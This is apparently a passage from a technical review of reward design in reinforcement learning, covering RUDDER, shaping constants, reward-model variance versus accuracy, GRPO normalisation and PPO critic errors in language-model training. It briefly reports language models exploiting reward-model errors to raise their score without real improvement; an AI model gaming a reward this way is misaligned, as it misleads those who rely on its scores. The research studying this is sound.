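With sparse rewards, an agent may fail because it never finds the reward, or because it finds the reward but doesn't learn from it. Luo separated these failures in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent reaches the only large reward by making the correct choice at every level. Luo trained each agent for 12,000 episodes. With 14 levels, where a random agent succeeds about once in 16,000 episodes, A2C found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training was zero. With 12 levels, it found the reward in all 15 runs and ended with a success rate of 89%.

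Finding the reward once or twice was evidently not enough. Part of the reason may be that bootstrapping passes information back slowly. In the four-square corridor, with a step size of 1, the value of the goal took four walks to reach the far end. With a step size of 0.1, each update moves an estimate only a tenth of the way to its target, so after the fourth walk the estimate at the far end is 0.00007 instead of 0.729. A critic can avoid this by waiting for the end of the episode and fitting the whole return, but then it has to average out the effects of everything else that happened after the action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of bootstrapped updates needed to correct an estimate can grow exponentially with the delay, and that a delayed reward can add noise to exponentially many estimates when the critic fits whole returns.

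### Moving a delayed reward to the step that earned it

RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) keeps the total reward of each episode but changes when the agent receives it. The theory assumes that episodes have a limited length, rewards are not discounted, and all reward arrives at the end.

Suppose an agent can pick up a key at step 3, currently does so half the time, and receives a reward of 10 at step 20 if it has the key. RUDDER trains a second network to predict the episode's final return at every step from everything that has happened so far. A well-trained network predicts 5 at steps 1 and 2. At step 3 the prediction rises to 10 if the agent takes the key or drops to 0 if it doesn't, and stays there. The new reward for each step is the change in the prediction, so the agent gets 5 at step 1, either 5 or −5 at step 3, and nothing afterwards. The total is still 10 or 0, but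 the agent is now rewarded for taking the key as soon as it does so.

If the predictions are wrong, RUDDER adds the remaining error to the end of the episode, so every episode has the same return under the original and redistributed rewards. Each policy's expected return is therefore also the same under both, and even a badly trained predictor leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

The main theorem describes the best possible redistribution for a given policy. It leaves no expected future reward at any step, and this happens exactly when

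expected new reward at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where Q is the value function for the original, delayed reward. The critic then has nothing to predict beyond the next reward, and can estimate the new Q-values by averaging immediate rewards. The new Q-values differ from the old ones by an amount that depends only on the state, so the advantages are the same. In the example, taking the key has an advantage of 5 under both rewards.

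Potential-based shaping can achieve the same thing, but only if the designer supplies the policy's exact state values as the potential. RUDDER instead learns its predictions from finished episodes. Its redistribution is ideal only for the policy that produced those episodes, so the predictor has to keep learning as the policy improves. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that it is hard to prove that the combined process ends at an optimal policy.

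RUDDER predicts the return with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Two successive predictions rely on nearly the same memory, so their errors are similar and mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A network that evaluates each state separately makes unrelated errors, and each one would become a false reward. A second problem arises if the state records what the agent has achieved. If the last state shows that the agent holds the key, for example, a network can predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the step at which the agent took the key. RUDDER therefore feeds the LSTM the changes between steps. In Atari games, the input is the difference between successive frames, along with the current frame.

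### What redistribution achieved

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks, storing the Q-values in a table. In one, the agent could approach a bomb for a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode, or run away and collect small immediate rewards. In another, only the first choice mattered, but later random events added noise to the return. RUDDER learned fastest in every task and at every delay, and its lead over bootstrapping methods grew exponentially with the delay.

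The remaining task compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping. The agent made 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affected the outcome. Moving up and then right gave a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other first two moves gave 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER was again exponentially faster, even though the shaping potentials came from its own reward redistribution. The difference is partly due to the learning rules, because the standard version of RUDDER averaged immediate rewards while the agents with shaping still bootstrapped.

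The test on 52 Atari games used deep networks throughout. It compared agents with and without RUDDER, both trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. They had the same networks and the same hyperparameters, which the researchers had tuned for the agent without RUDDER. The critic learned the values of the redistributed reward in the agent with RUDDER and of the original reward in the other. The agent with RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and slower in 20. Its final score was higher in 29 games and lower in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The clearest gains were in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which the researchers picked out because their rewards come long after the actions that earn them.

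This is one of the cleaner tests of equivalent rewards with deep networks, since the agents differed only in the redistribution. The result suggests that making the value function easier to learn helps a great deal when delay is the main obstacle, and not much otherwise. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, because the LSTM takes extra time to train and can introduce false rewards. It also can't help before the agent has received any reward, because there is no return to redistribute. Process rewards for language models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, address a similar delay problem.

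Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, learned the potential from related tasks, such as other mazes from the same family. Their network estimates the state value and the advantages separately, and the state value serves as the potential for new tasks. They report much faster learning, even when they trained the potential with DQN and used it for an agent with continuous actions. They also question the usual explanation for why the optimal values make a good potential, which is that the value function becomes easier to fit because only the nonzero Q-values remain to be learned. They point out that an agent doesn't know in advance which Q-values are zero. They argue that the potential helps mainly because, on average, any suboptimal action immediately earns a negative reward, as in the corridor.

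### The same potential with a different constant

A designer who has a good potential can still spoil it by adding the wrong constant. Müller and Kudenko tested this with the constant they propose for offsetting the usual reward and the initial estimates. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every nonterminal state adds b to the reward for every ordinary step. With a usual reward of r and initial estimates of Q₀, they recommend

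b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

The researchers trained tabular agents on a grid with a discount factor of 0.95, using a potential that reflected the exact distance to the goal and initial estimates of −1, 0 or 1. With a reward of 1 at the goal, each agent found the best route within 250,000 steps when b had the recommended value but failed with every other value they tried, even though the potential gave it correct guidance at every step.

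Under a penalty of 1 per step, the recommended b worked less reliably. With initial estimates of 0, the formula gives a b of 1, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode, even when the episode ends because it reached the time limit of 250 steps. Some agents happened to be in an ordinary square when time ran out, collected the bonus and kept returning to it. Each run either succeeded quickly or got stuck until the end of training.

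The experiments with DQN used two classic control problems and a discount factor of 0.99. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The potential was higher when the pole was more upright. The agent learned faster and ended with a better policy than without shaping when b was 0 or below, but it hardly learned to balance the pole when b was above 0.

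With b = 1, the constant lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 100, which adds 1 to the reward for each step the pole stays up and 100 to the reward for dropping it. Balancing is still the best policy, because the extra 1 per step is also worth 100 in total if it continues forever. The failure occurs because an untrained network estimates values between about −1 and 1, so its estimates don't reflect the long stream of small rewards, whereas it receives the bonus of 100 the first time the pole falls.

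In Mountain Car, which has a penalty of 1 per step, the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with b at 0 or 1, and did best with 1, which cancels the step penalty. Episodes in this task end in success unless they reach the time limit, so the bonus for ending an episode usually rewards success. The DQN agents did not get stuck at time limits as the tabular agents had. The same constant is disastrous in Cart Pole because episodes there end in failure.

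These failures show that leaving the optimal policy unchanged guarantees little about learning. Most of the effect comes from the mismatch between early estimates and rewards, which determines what the agent tries first. The failures don't show that one value function is harder for a network to represent than another.

Small steps cause a problem that no constant can fix. With a positive potential, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is negative whenever the improvement is less than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, an improvement of less than about 0.005 earns a penalty. Robots and simulated vehicles often progress by such small amounts in a single step. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by replacing the potential with an exponential version, 32 to the power of the original. Any improvement in the original potential above about 0.003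 then earns a positive shaping reward, whatever the starting potential.

### Dense rewards against a plain time penalty

Robotics researchers often reward each movement according to how close it brings the robot to its target. Such rewards give information at every step, but they are usually not potential-based, and their optimal policy may differ from the task's. Suppose one route reaches the target in four steps, with distances of 5, 5, 5 and 0 after each step, and another takes six steps, with distances of 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the penalty at each step is the distance to the target, the totals are 15 for the four-step route and 6 for the six-step route. The slower route therefore scores better, although it would score worse under a penalty of 1 per step.

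*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) compares two rewards for training an agent to bring a sample to a target orientation. One is a dense reward based on the direction and size of each movement, and the other is a constant penalty of −1 per step. Both add 100 for reaching the target. The constant penalty is easy to specify correctly but doesn't indicate which way to move. Over five runs, the agent learned more slowly with the constant penalty but ended with the same performance.

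*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in experiments with real robots, agents learned faster at first with dense rewards but ended up with better policies when trained with a constant time penalty. The agents trained with the time penalty did better even by the dense measures, which would not be expected if the dense rewards were merely incorrect. The dense rewards therefore made a fair policy easier to learn but a good one harder, and a designer who compared only the early parts of the learning curves would choose the wrong reward.

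One possible explanation is that a dense reward draws the agent into behaviour that earns a fairly high reward, after which it has little incentive to try anything else. Under a time penalty, every failure is equally bad, so the agent keeps searching. This would agree with the chain of 60 states, where adding rewards for subgoals slowed learning. However, the agent must be able to reach the target by trial and error, because otherwise a constant penalty gives it nothing to learn from.

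### Which effects a better learner removes

Sensitivity to scale is mostly a defect of the learner. Luo mainly studied Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search that carries a memory from one update to the next. On the game Catch, Disco103 scored at least 0.97 with reward multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, and 0.83 at 0.001. When Luo reset the memory after every update, it still scored about 0.99 at multipliers of 1 and above, but only 0.18 at 0.1 and close to zero below that. The reward, the game and the agent's network were the same in both cases, so the failure to learn from small rewards was specific to the version of the learner whose memory was reset.

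The difficulty of learning from delayed rewards is also partly due to the learner. RUDDER computes an easier reward from the original one, with no further information from the designer. To do this, it needs a second network that learns which events matter, and this takes more data when later events are random. A critic that must detect an advantage of 1/330 of the total value also needs precise estimates, even if normalisation makes the actor's update the right size.

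Better normalisation or credit assignment can't supply information the agent has never received. Before its first success, an agent under a sparse reward has no evidence about where the goal is, and a potential based on distance to the goal gives it some. Exploring more systematically can partly make up for this, but may take impractically long in a large enough environment. This is the strongest reason for a designer to keep adjusting the reward as learners improve, but it applies only when the designer knows something about the task that the agent would otherwise have to discover.

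## Experiments with language models: reward models that rank well and teach slowly

A language model has already learned a great deal when reinforcement learning begins, so it rarely has to search blindly for reward like an agent in a long corridor. But nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a reward model on people's judgments. That reward model can rank answers perfectly and still give the language model very little to learn from.

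### Training from human feedback

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model r to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

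where x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the answers. If the scores differ by 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so the data can't show whether one prompt deserves higher scores than another.

The reward model then takes over from the people. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the language model might drift into strange text that exploits flaws in r, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

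average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(current policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In this setting, a prompt is a state, a whole answer is a single action, and the episode then ends. Some methods, including PPO, still train a critic, but RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, does not. In its smallest form, it samples two answers to each prompt and compares their scores. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the update raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the second, both in proportion to the 0.3 difference.

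### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that r puts in the same order as the true reward r*:

accuracy = P[r(x, y) − r(x, y′) has the same sign as r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)]

Reward variance depends on the sizes of the differences:

variance = E[(r(x, y) − average score)²] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the current policy. The second form is half the average squared difference between their rewards, and RLOO uses that difference to compute its update.

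Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and A is truly the best and D the worst. Two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Probability under the policy | Wide model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| C | 49% | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| D | 1% | −1 | −1 |

Both models have an accuracy of 100% and the same range of scores. Their variances are 0.265 and 0.022, because the policy nearly always writes B or C, and the flat model gives those two nearly the same score. For a policy that wrote A and D each 49% of the time, the variances would be 0.985 and 0.980, and the two models would be about equally informative.

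### What the theorems establish

Razin and colleagues prove that the time policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is averaged over the training prompts for the starting policy. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound's constant is inversely proportional to the square of the maximum answer length, so the bound is more useful for showing how training time scales than for predicting how long a particular run will take.

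A short argument explains the cube root. The gradient weights each answer by the distance between its score and the average. Answers within some distance c of the average contribute at most an amount proportional to c. By Chebyshev's inequality, all other answers have a combined probability of at most variance/c², which limits their contribution to that order. The sum c + variance/c² is smallest when c is proportional to the cube root of the variance, so the gradient is at most on the order of that cube root. Razin and colleagues also prove that a gradient limited in this way can't grow quickly during training.

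Their next theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. A perfectly accurate one takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by the chosen amount, while an almost entirely inaccurate one takes a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of some good answer. The inaccurate model scores that answer 1 and all the others near 0, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. The proof assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer.

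The accurate model in the proof has all its scores in a narrow range. It could be the true reward divided by a large number, in which case a higher learning rate and a smaller penalty would fix the problem. But Razin and colleagues note that a model can also be flat only for the starting policy, if it gives high scores only to answers that this policy rarely writes. The flat model in the table is like this, and multiplying its scores would not widen the gap between B and C relative to the gap between A and D.

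The proof that a reward model can suit one language model and not another uses two good answers and two reward models. Each reward model gives 1 to a different good answer and −1 to everything else. A policy that often writes the first answer learns quickly from the reward model that rewards that answer and arbitrarily slowly from the other. The reverse holds for a policy that often writes the second answer, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward.

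High variance does not guarantee fast learning, since the first theorem gives only a minimum time. Shang and colleagues study a case with a true reward of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. If the policy starts with a probability of 1% for the best answer and 20% for the mediocre one, the variance is 0.54. Lowering the mediocre answer's score to −1 cuts the variance to 0.04, yet the policy reaches the best answer much sooner. Under the true reward, the mediocre answer soon takes nearly all the probability, leaving few different answers to compare, and the policy almost stops changing. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts rare enough.

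They found the same problem when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. If one constraint was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas the model learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. If the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

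### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model in place of human judges to define the true reward. They then trained five new reward models on its rankings, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from Pythia rather than a public dataset. To make a sixth, they multiplied the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking but gives the answers to each of those prompts nearly equal scores.

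| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

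They then trained Pythia on each reward with RLOO. The flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one learned model even raised the true reward more than training directly on the true reward did. With longer training on a learned model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because Pythia began to exploit the model's errors. Training on accurate rewards also reached a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

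Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, at 0.940. Accuracy alone had a correlation of −0.397, partly because the set included a perfectly accurate model built to have low variance. The correlation with variance was weaker in the repeats with a smaller Pythia model.

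| Setting | Variance alone | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another true reward | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, another way of scaling scores | 0.279 | 0.808 |

These figures are rough because each row has only six models. Variance predicted the gain in the score used for training much more reliably, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98. That fits the theory, since a language model can quickly raise its score from an inaccurate reward model without improving by the true standard.

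Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. A fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B gained most from the reward model that scored 74.5, while the instruction-tuned version gained most from the one that scored 90.9. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest reward variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward.

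### How much of the effect is slowness

RLOO trains no critic, so poor approximation of a value function can't explain these results. Their evidence about learnability concerns the gradient. But the flattened reward differs from the true reward in its optimal policy as well as in the strength of its gradient, because of the penalty for drifting.

Without the penalty, the optimal policy always writes the top-ranked answer, so all perfectly accurate reward models are equivalent. With it, as Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, the optimal policy is

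optimal probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, but stretching or squeezing the scores does. In the four-answer example with λ at 0.2, the wide model's optimal policy produces the best answer, A, 20% of the time and B 80%. The flat model may be slower to learn from, but its optimal policy produces A 59% of the time, B 25% and C 15%.

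In the Pythia experiment, λ was 0.05. Under the true reward, a score difference of 1 therefore multiplies the optimal odds between two answers by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. On the half of the prompts where the reward was multiplied by 0.001, the same difference changes the odds by about 2%, so Pythia would have stayed close to its starting policy however long it trained. Part of its smaller gain under the flattened reward therefore reflects a different optimum, not slower learning. The theorems hold without any penalty, so slow learning doesn't depend on this change in the optimum, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

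The variances in the table also depend on how Razin and colleagues scaled the rewards. They divided each reward by its standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. The true reward's variance of 0.256 therefore means that about a quarter of its variation was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts and didn't affect which answer to a prompt was best. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before scaling would enlarge the differences between its answers without changing their ranking.

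For the last repeat in the correlation table, the researchers instead divided each reward by its typical spread within prompts. This gives all the rewards the same average variance, so the variance term in the theorem's bound no longer distinguishes them. The original variances still correlated at 0.936 with the gain in the training score, so they must also reflect something else, perhaps how evenly a reward's variance is distributed over the prompts.

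### Normalising scores within a group

GRPO, a widely used method without a critic, samples a group of answers to each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares it with two variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update.

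The division cancels any multiplier shared by all answers to a prompt, so, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, a designer who wants such a multiplier to have an effect must apply it after the division. The factor of 0.001 in the flattened reward is such a multiplier, so GRPO should learn from that reward almost exactly as it would from the true one. Razin and colleagues did not test this, because their GRPO runs covered only the four public reward models.

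*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per group, the division leaves only the sign of the score difference, so two reward models with the same ranking produce the same updates. In larger groups, other changes to the scores, such as passing them through a sigmoid, still affect the updates. For a group containing A, B and C once each, the wide model's normalised scores are 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34, and the flat model's are 1.41, −0.60 and −0.81, so the update makes B more likely under the wide model and less likely under the flat one.

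Low variance still slows learning when every answer is either right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with large groups, GRPO in effect maximises (2/π) arcsin √p instead of the success probability p. The slope with respect to the log-odds of success is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), so it falls by a factor of 5 instead of 25 between p = 0.5 and p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, however, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time. All eight scores are then equal, and normalising them can't create a difference.

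Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges errors in the scores as well as real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate on a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers in experiments with a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

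Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can also make a correct reward incorrect. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a language model to forecast events, using a reward that is highest on average when the model states accurate probabilities. With the division, the stated probabilities got worse as training went on, mainly because they became too extreme. The model's top choice was correct about as often with the division as without it. Division preserves the ranking of scores within a group but changes the sizes of the differences between them, which carried information about confidence that the ranking did not.

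In Razin and colleagues' runs with the public reward models, GRPO removed the differences between reward models when training the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, where gains in true reward ranged from 0.274 to 0.290, a spread within the noise. Differences remained for Pythia-1B, where gains ranged from 0.067 to 0.131 and the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain.

### Benchmarks against training results

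If accuracy were enough, a reward model's benchmark score would predict how much a language model improves when it trains on that reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark scores with performance in two uses of reward models. One is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, benchmark scores correlated with performance at 0.87. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, because only the ranking matters.

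The results were different when Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model or had been trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the top-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement.

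This supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, but it does not show that variance is the reason. A reward model from another family may give this language model's answers nearly equal scores, but it may also be less accurate on them. PPO also trains a critic, which may be harder to train with some reward models than with others.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tried to improve on ordinary accuracy with a measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answers all score below the policy's average, since training would not make those answers more likely. This measure usually predicted gains better than accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a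 rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. Neither accuracy nor these refinements can yet replace a trial run with the language model to be trained.

### Attempts to raise the variance

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying all scores by a constant did not change their results, and they warn that this scaling also multiplies the noise. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) uses a more elaborate adjustment to raise the variance of the scores under the starting policy, and infers from Razin and colleagues' bound that training will be faster. The bound gives only a minimum training time, so it can't establish this on its own, as the example with the mediocre answer shows.

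*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to discrete rewards and justifies this with the same theory. But noise with a mean of zero doesn't change any answer's expected score, so it doesn't change the exact gradient that the theorems describe. Any benefit must have another source, such as random updates that keep changing the policy when all the answers in a group have the same score.

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and choose which prompts to train on. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to its reward variance, and selects training prompts partly by that variance. Guo and colleagues apply a similar idea to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They measure how much the strength of preference varies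 across pairs of answers to a prompt, and prove that the gradient is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance. In a test with human judgments, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on all of them. This kind of selection speeds up learning without changing any scores, but it may neglect prompts on which the model's answers are all equally bad.

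Low variance in reward scores can also accurately reflect what people think. If 95% of people prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the scores 2.94 apart. If 55% do, the difference is 0.20. Widening that smaller difference would strengthen the training signal but overstate how much people agree. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the standard model can express disagreement only by shrinking the difference between scores. Their alternative predicts an average score and an uncertainty for each answer, and it improved results in PPO training. The "variance" in their title is this uncertainty about a single answer, not the spread of scores across answers.

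## Experiments with language models: errors of the critic

Unlike RLOO and GRPO, PPO trains a critic, which has to learn the values of partial answers. Several studies from 2026 measured the critic's errors and tested how improving or removing the critic affects the language model.

### The chance of success, token by token

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) model text generation as a Markov decision process in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and each action adds a token. In most cases the only reward comes at the end, and the discount factor γ is 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the current policy will finish it correctly.

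The result of adding a token is certain, so the Q-value of a token is simply the value of the longer text. The token's advantage is the change in the chance of success:

A(sₜ, token) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose a model attempts a problem in three steps. Its chance of success is 0.5 at the start and after a routine first step. A mistake in the second step lowers it to 0.1, and the final answer is wrong. The true advantages of the steps are 0, −0.4 and −0.1. A critic that outputs 0.5 throughout is right about how hard the problem is, but it can't identify the mistake.

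### How PPO and GRPO use the score

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, maximises the average over tokens of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A]

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. This discourages large changes based on a single batch of answers.

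The advantage A comes from the critic. At each token, PPO computes the bootstrapping error δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) and adds up the later errors with decreasing weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the estimate is the change in the critic's values. When λ and γ are both 1, the sum telescopes to the final reward minus V(sₜ). The table applies both settings to the failed answer.

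| Estimate | Step 1 | Step 2 (the slip) | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Accurate critic, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Flat critic, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Accurate critic, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Flat critic, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With λ at 0, the flat critic puts all the blame on the last step, and more answers would not correct this bias. With λ at 1, both critics wrongly blame the first step of this answer, but other answers that begin the same way will succeed, and the errors average out. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) explains why the policy gradient at λ = 1 is correct on average for any critic. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to 1, so subtracting the same number from all their advantages does not change the expected gradient. A bad critic adds noise at λ = 1 and also adds bias at lower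 values, though lower values usually reduce the noise from the final outcome.

GRPO drops the critic and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's normalised score within its group. If half the answers are right, every token in a wrong answer gets −0.5 before division by the standard deviation, as in the last row of the table. In effect, GRPO uses a critic whose estimate depends only on how hard the prompt is.

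*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the language model DeepSeek-R1, trained with GRPO, reasoned well. Developers cited critics' memory use and unreliable value estimates, and the simplicity of training without them.

### Bad starts and fading rewards

VC-PPO, an earlier method from 2025, tried to fix PPO for long answers by addressing two faults that *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls initialisation bias and reward decay. Initialisation bias arises because a new critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model or the language model. Neither has learned to predict from a partial answer how often the current policy will succeed, so the earliest advantages can be systematically wrong. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic before the policy starts to change.

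Reward decay occurs because the weight of the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ with every token back from the end. With λ at 0.95, a token 100 places from the end receives 0.6% of the reward. In an answer of 8,192 tokens, the first token receives almost none of it and depends entirely on the critic. If the critic's training targets use the same λ, the critic also has to learn early values from its estimates at later tokens, much as information travelled back one square per walk in the corridor. VC-PPO sets λ to 1 for the critic's targets.

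The best λ for the policy can be just below 1. Venkatraman and colleagues compared 1 with 0.999888, which preserves about 40% of the final reward over 8,192 tokens. The lower value gave clearly higher rewards on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, but a search that tried only 0.95 and 1 would have missed it.

### When a critic does harm

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, test a critic by its explained variance:

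EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂)/Var(G)

where G is the final reward and V̂ is the critic's estimate. They split the variance of G into a part that comes from real differences between states, P_B, and a part that comes from chance afterwards, R. If the critic's errors have variance P_A, then

EV = (P_B − P_A)/(P_B + R)

Suppose the chance of success is 0.2 in half of the states and 0.8 in the rest. P_B is 0.09 and R is 0.16. A perfect critic has an EV of only 0.36, because no critic can predict chance events. EV falls to 0.2 if the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and to −0.28 if the standard deviation is 0.4. When EV is negative, the critic's errors are larger than the differences it is supposed to detect, and the average score would be a better baseline.

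Pan and colleagues trained a language model with PPO to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For about the first 150 steps, EV stayed low, the gradients were large, and the success rate was poor and unstable. Using the average score instead of the critic during the first 50 steps sped up learning, and so did training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand. To test whether a worse critic hurts performance, they added noise to a well-trained critic in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew, and eventually collapsed.

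The EVPO method computes EV for each group of answers and uses the critic only when EV is positive. The table gives each method's best validation success rate.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.314 | 0.156 | 0.604 |
| FrozenLake | 0.611 | 0.234 | 0.684 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.303 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.416 |

Each figure is based on 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the small gaps in mathematics are weak evidence. The Sokoban result is much larger and fits the interventions, because a policy that avoids the critic's worst phase ends up far better than one trained with the same critic throughout.

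### Value flattening

A critic can pass the explained-variance test (EV above zero) by predicting which answers will succeed, without tracking what happens within each answer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in PPO critics and named it value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*.

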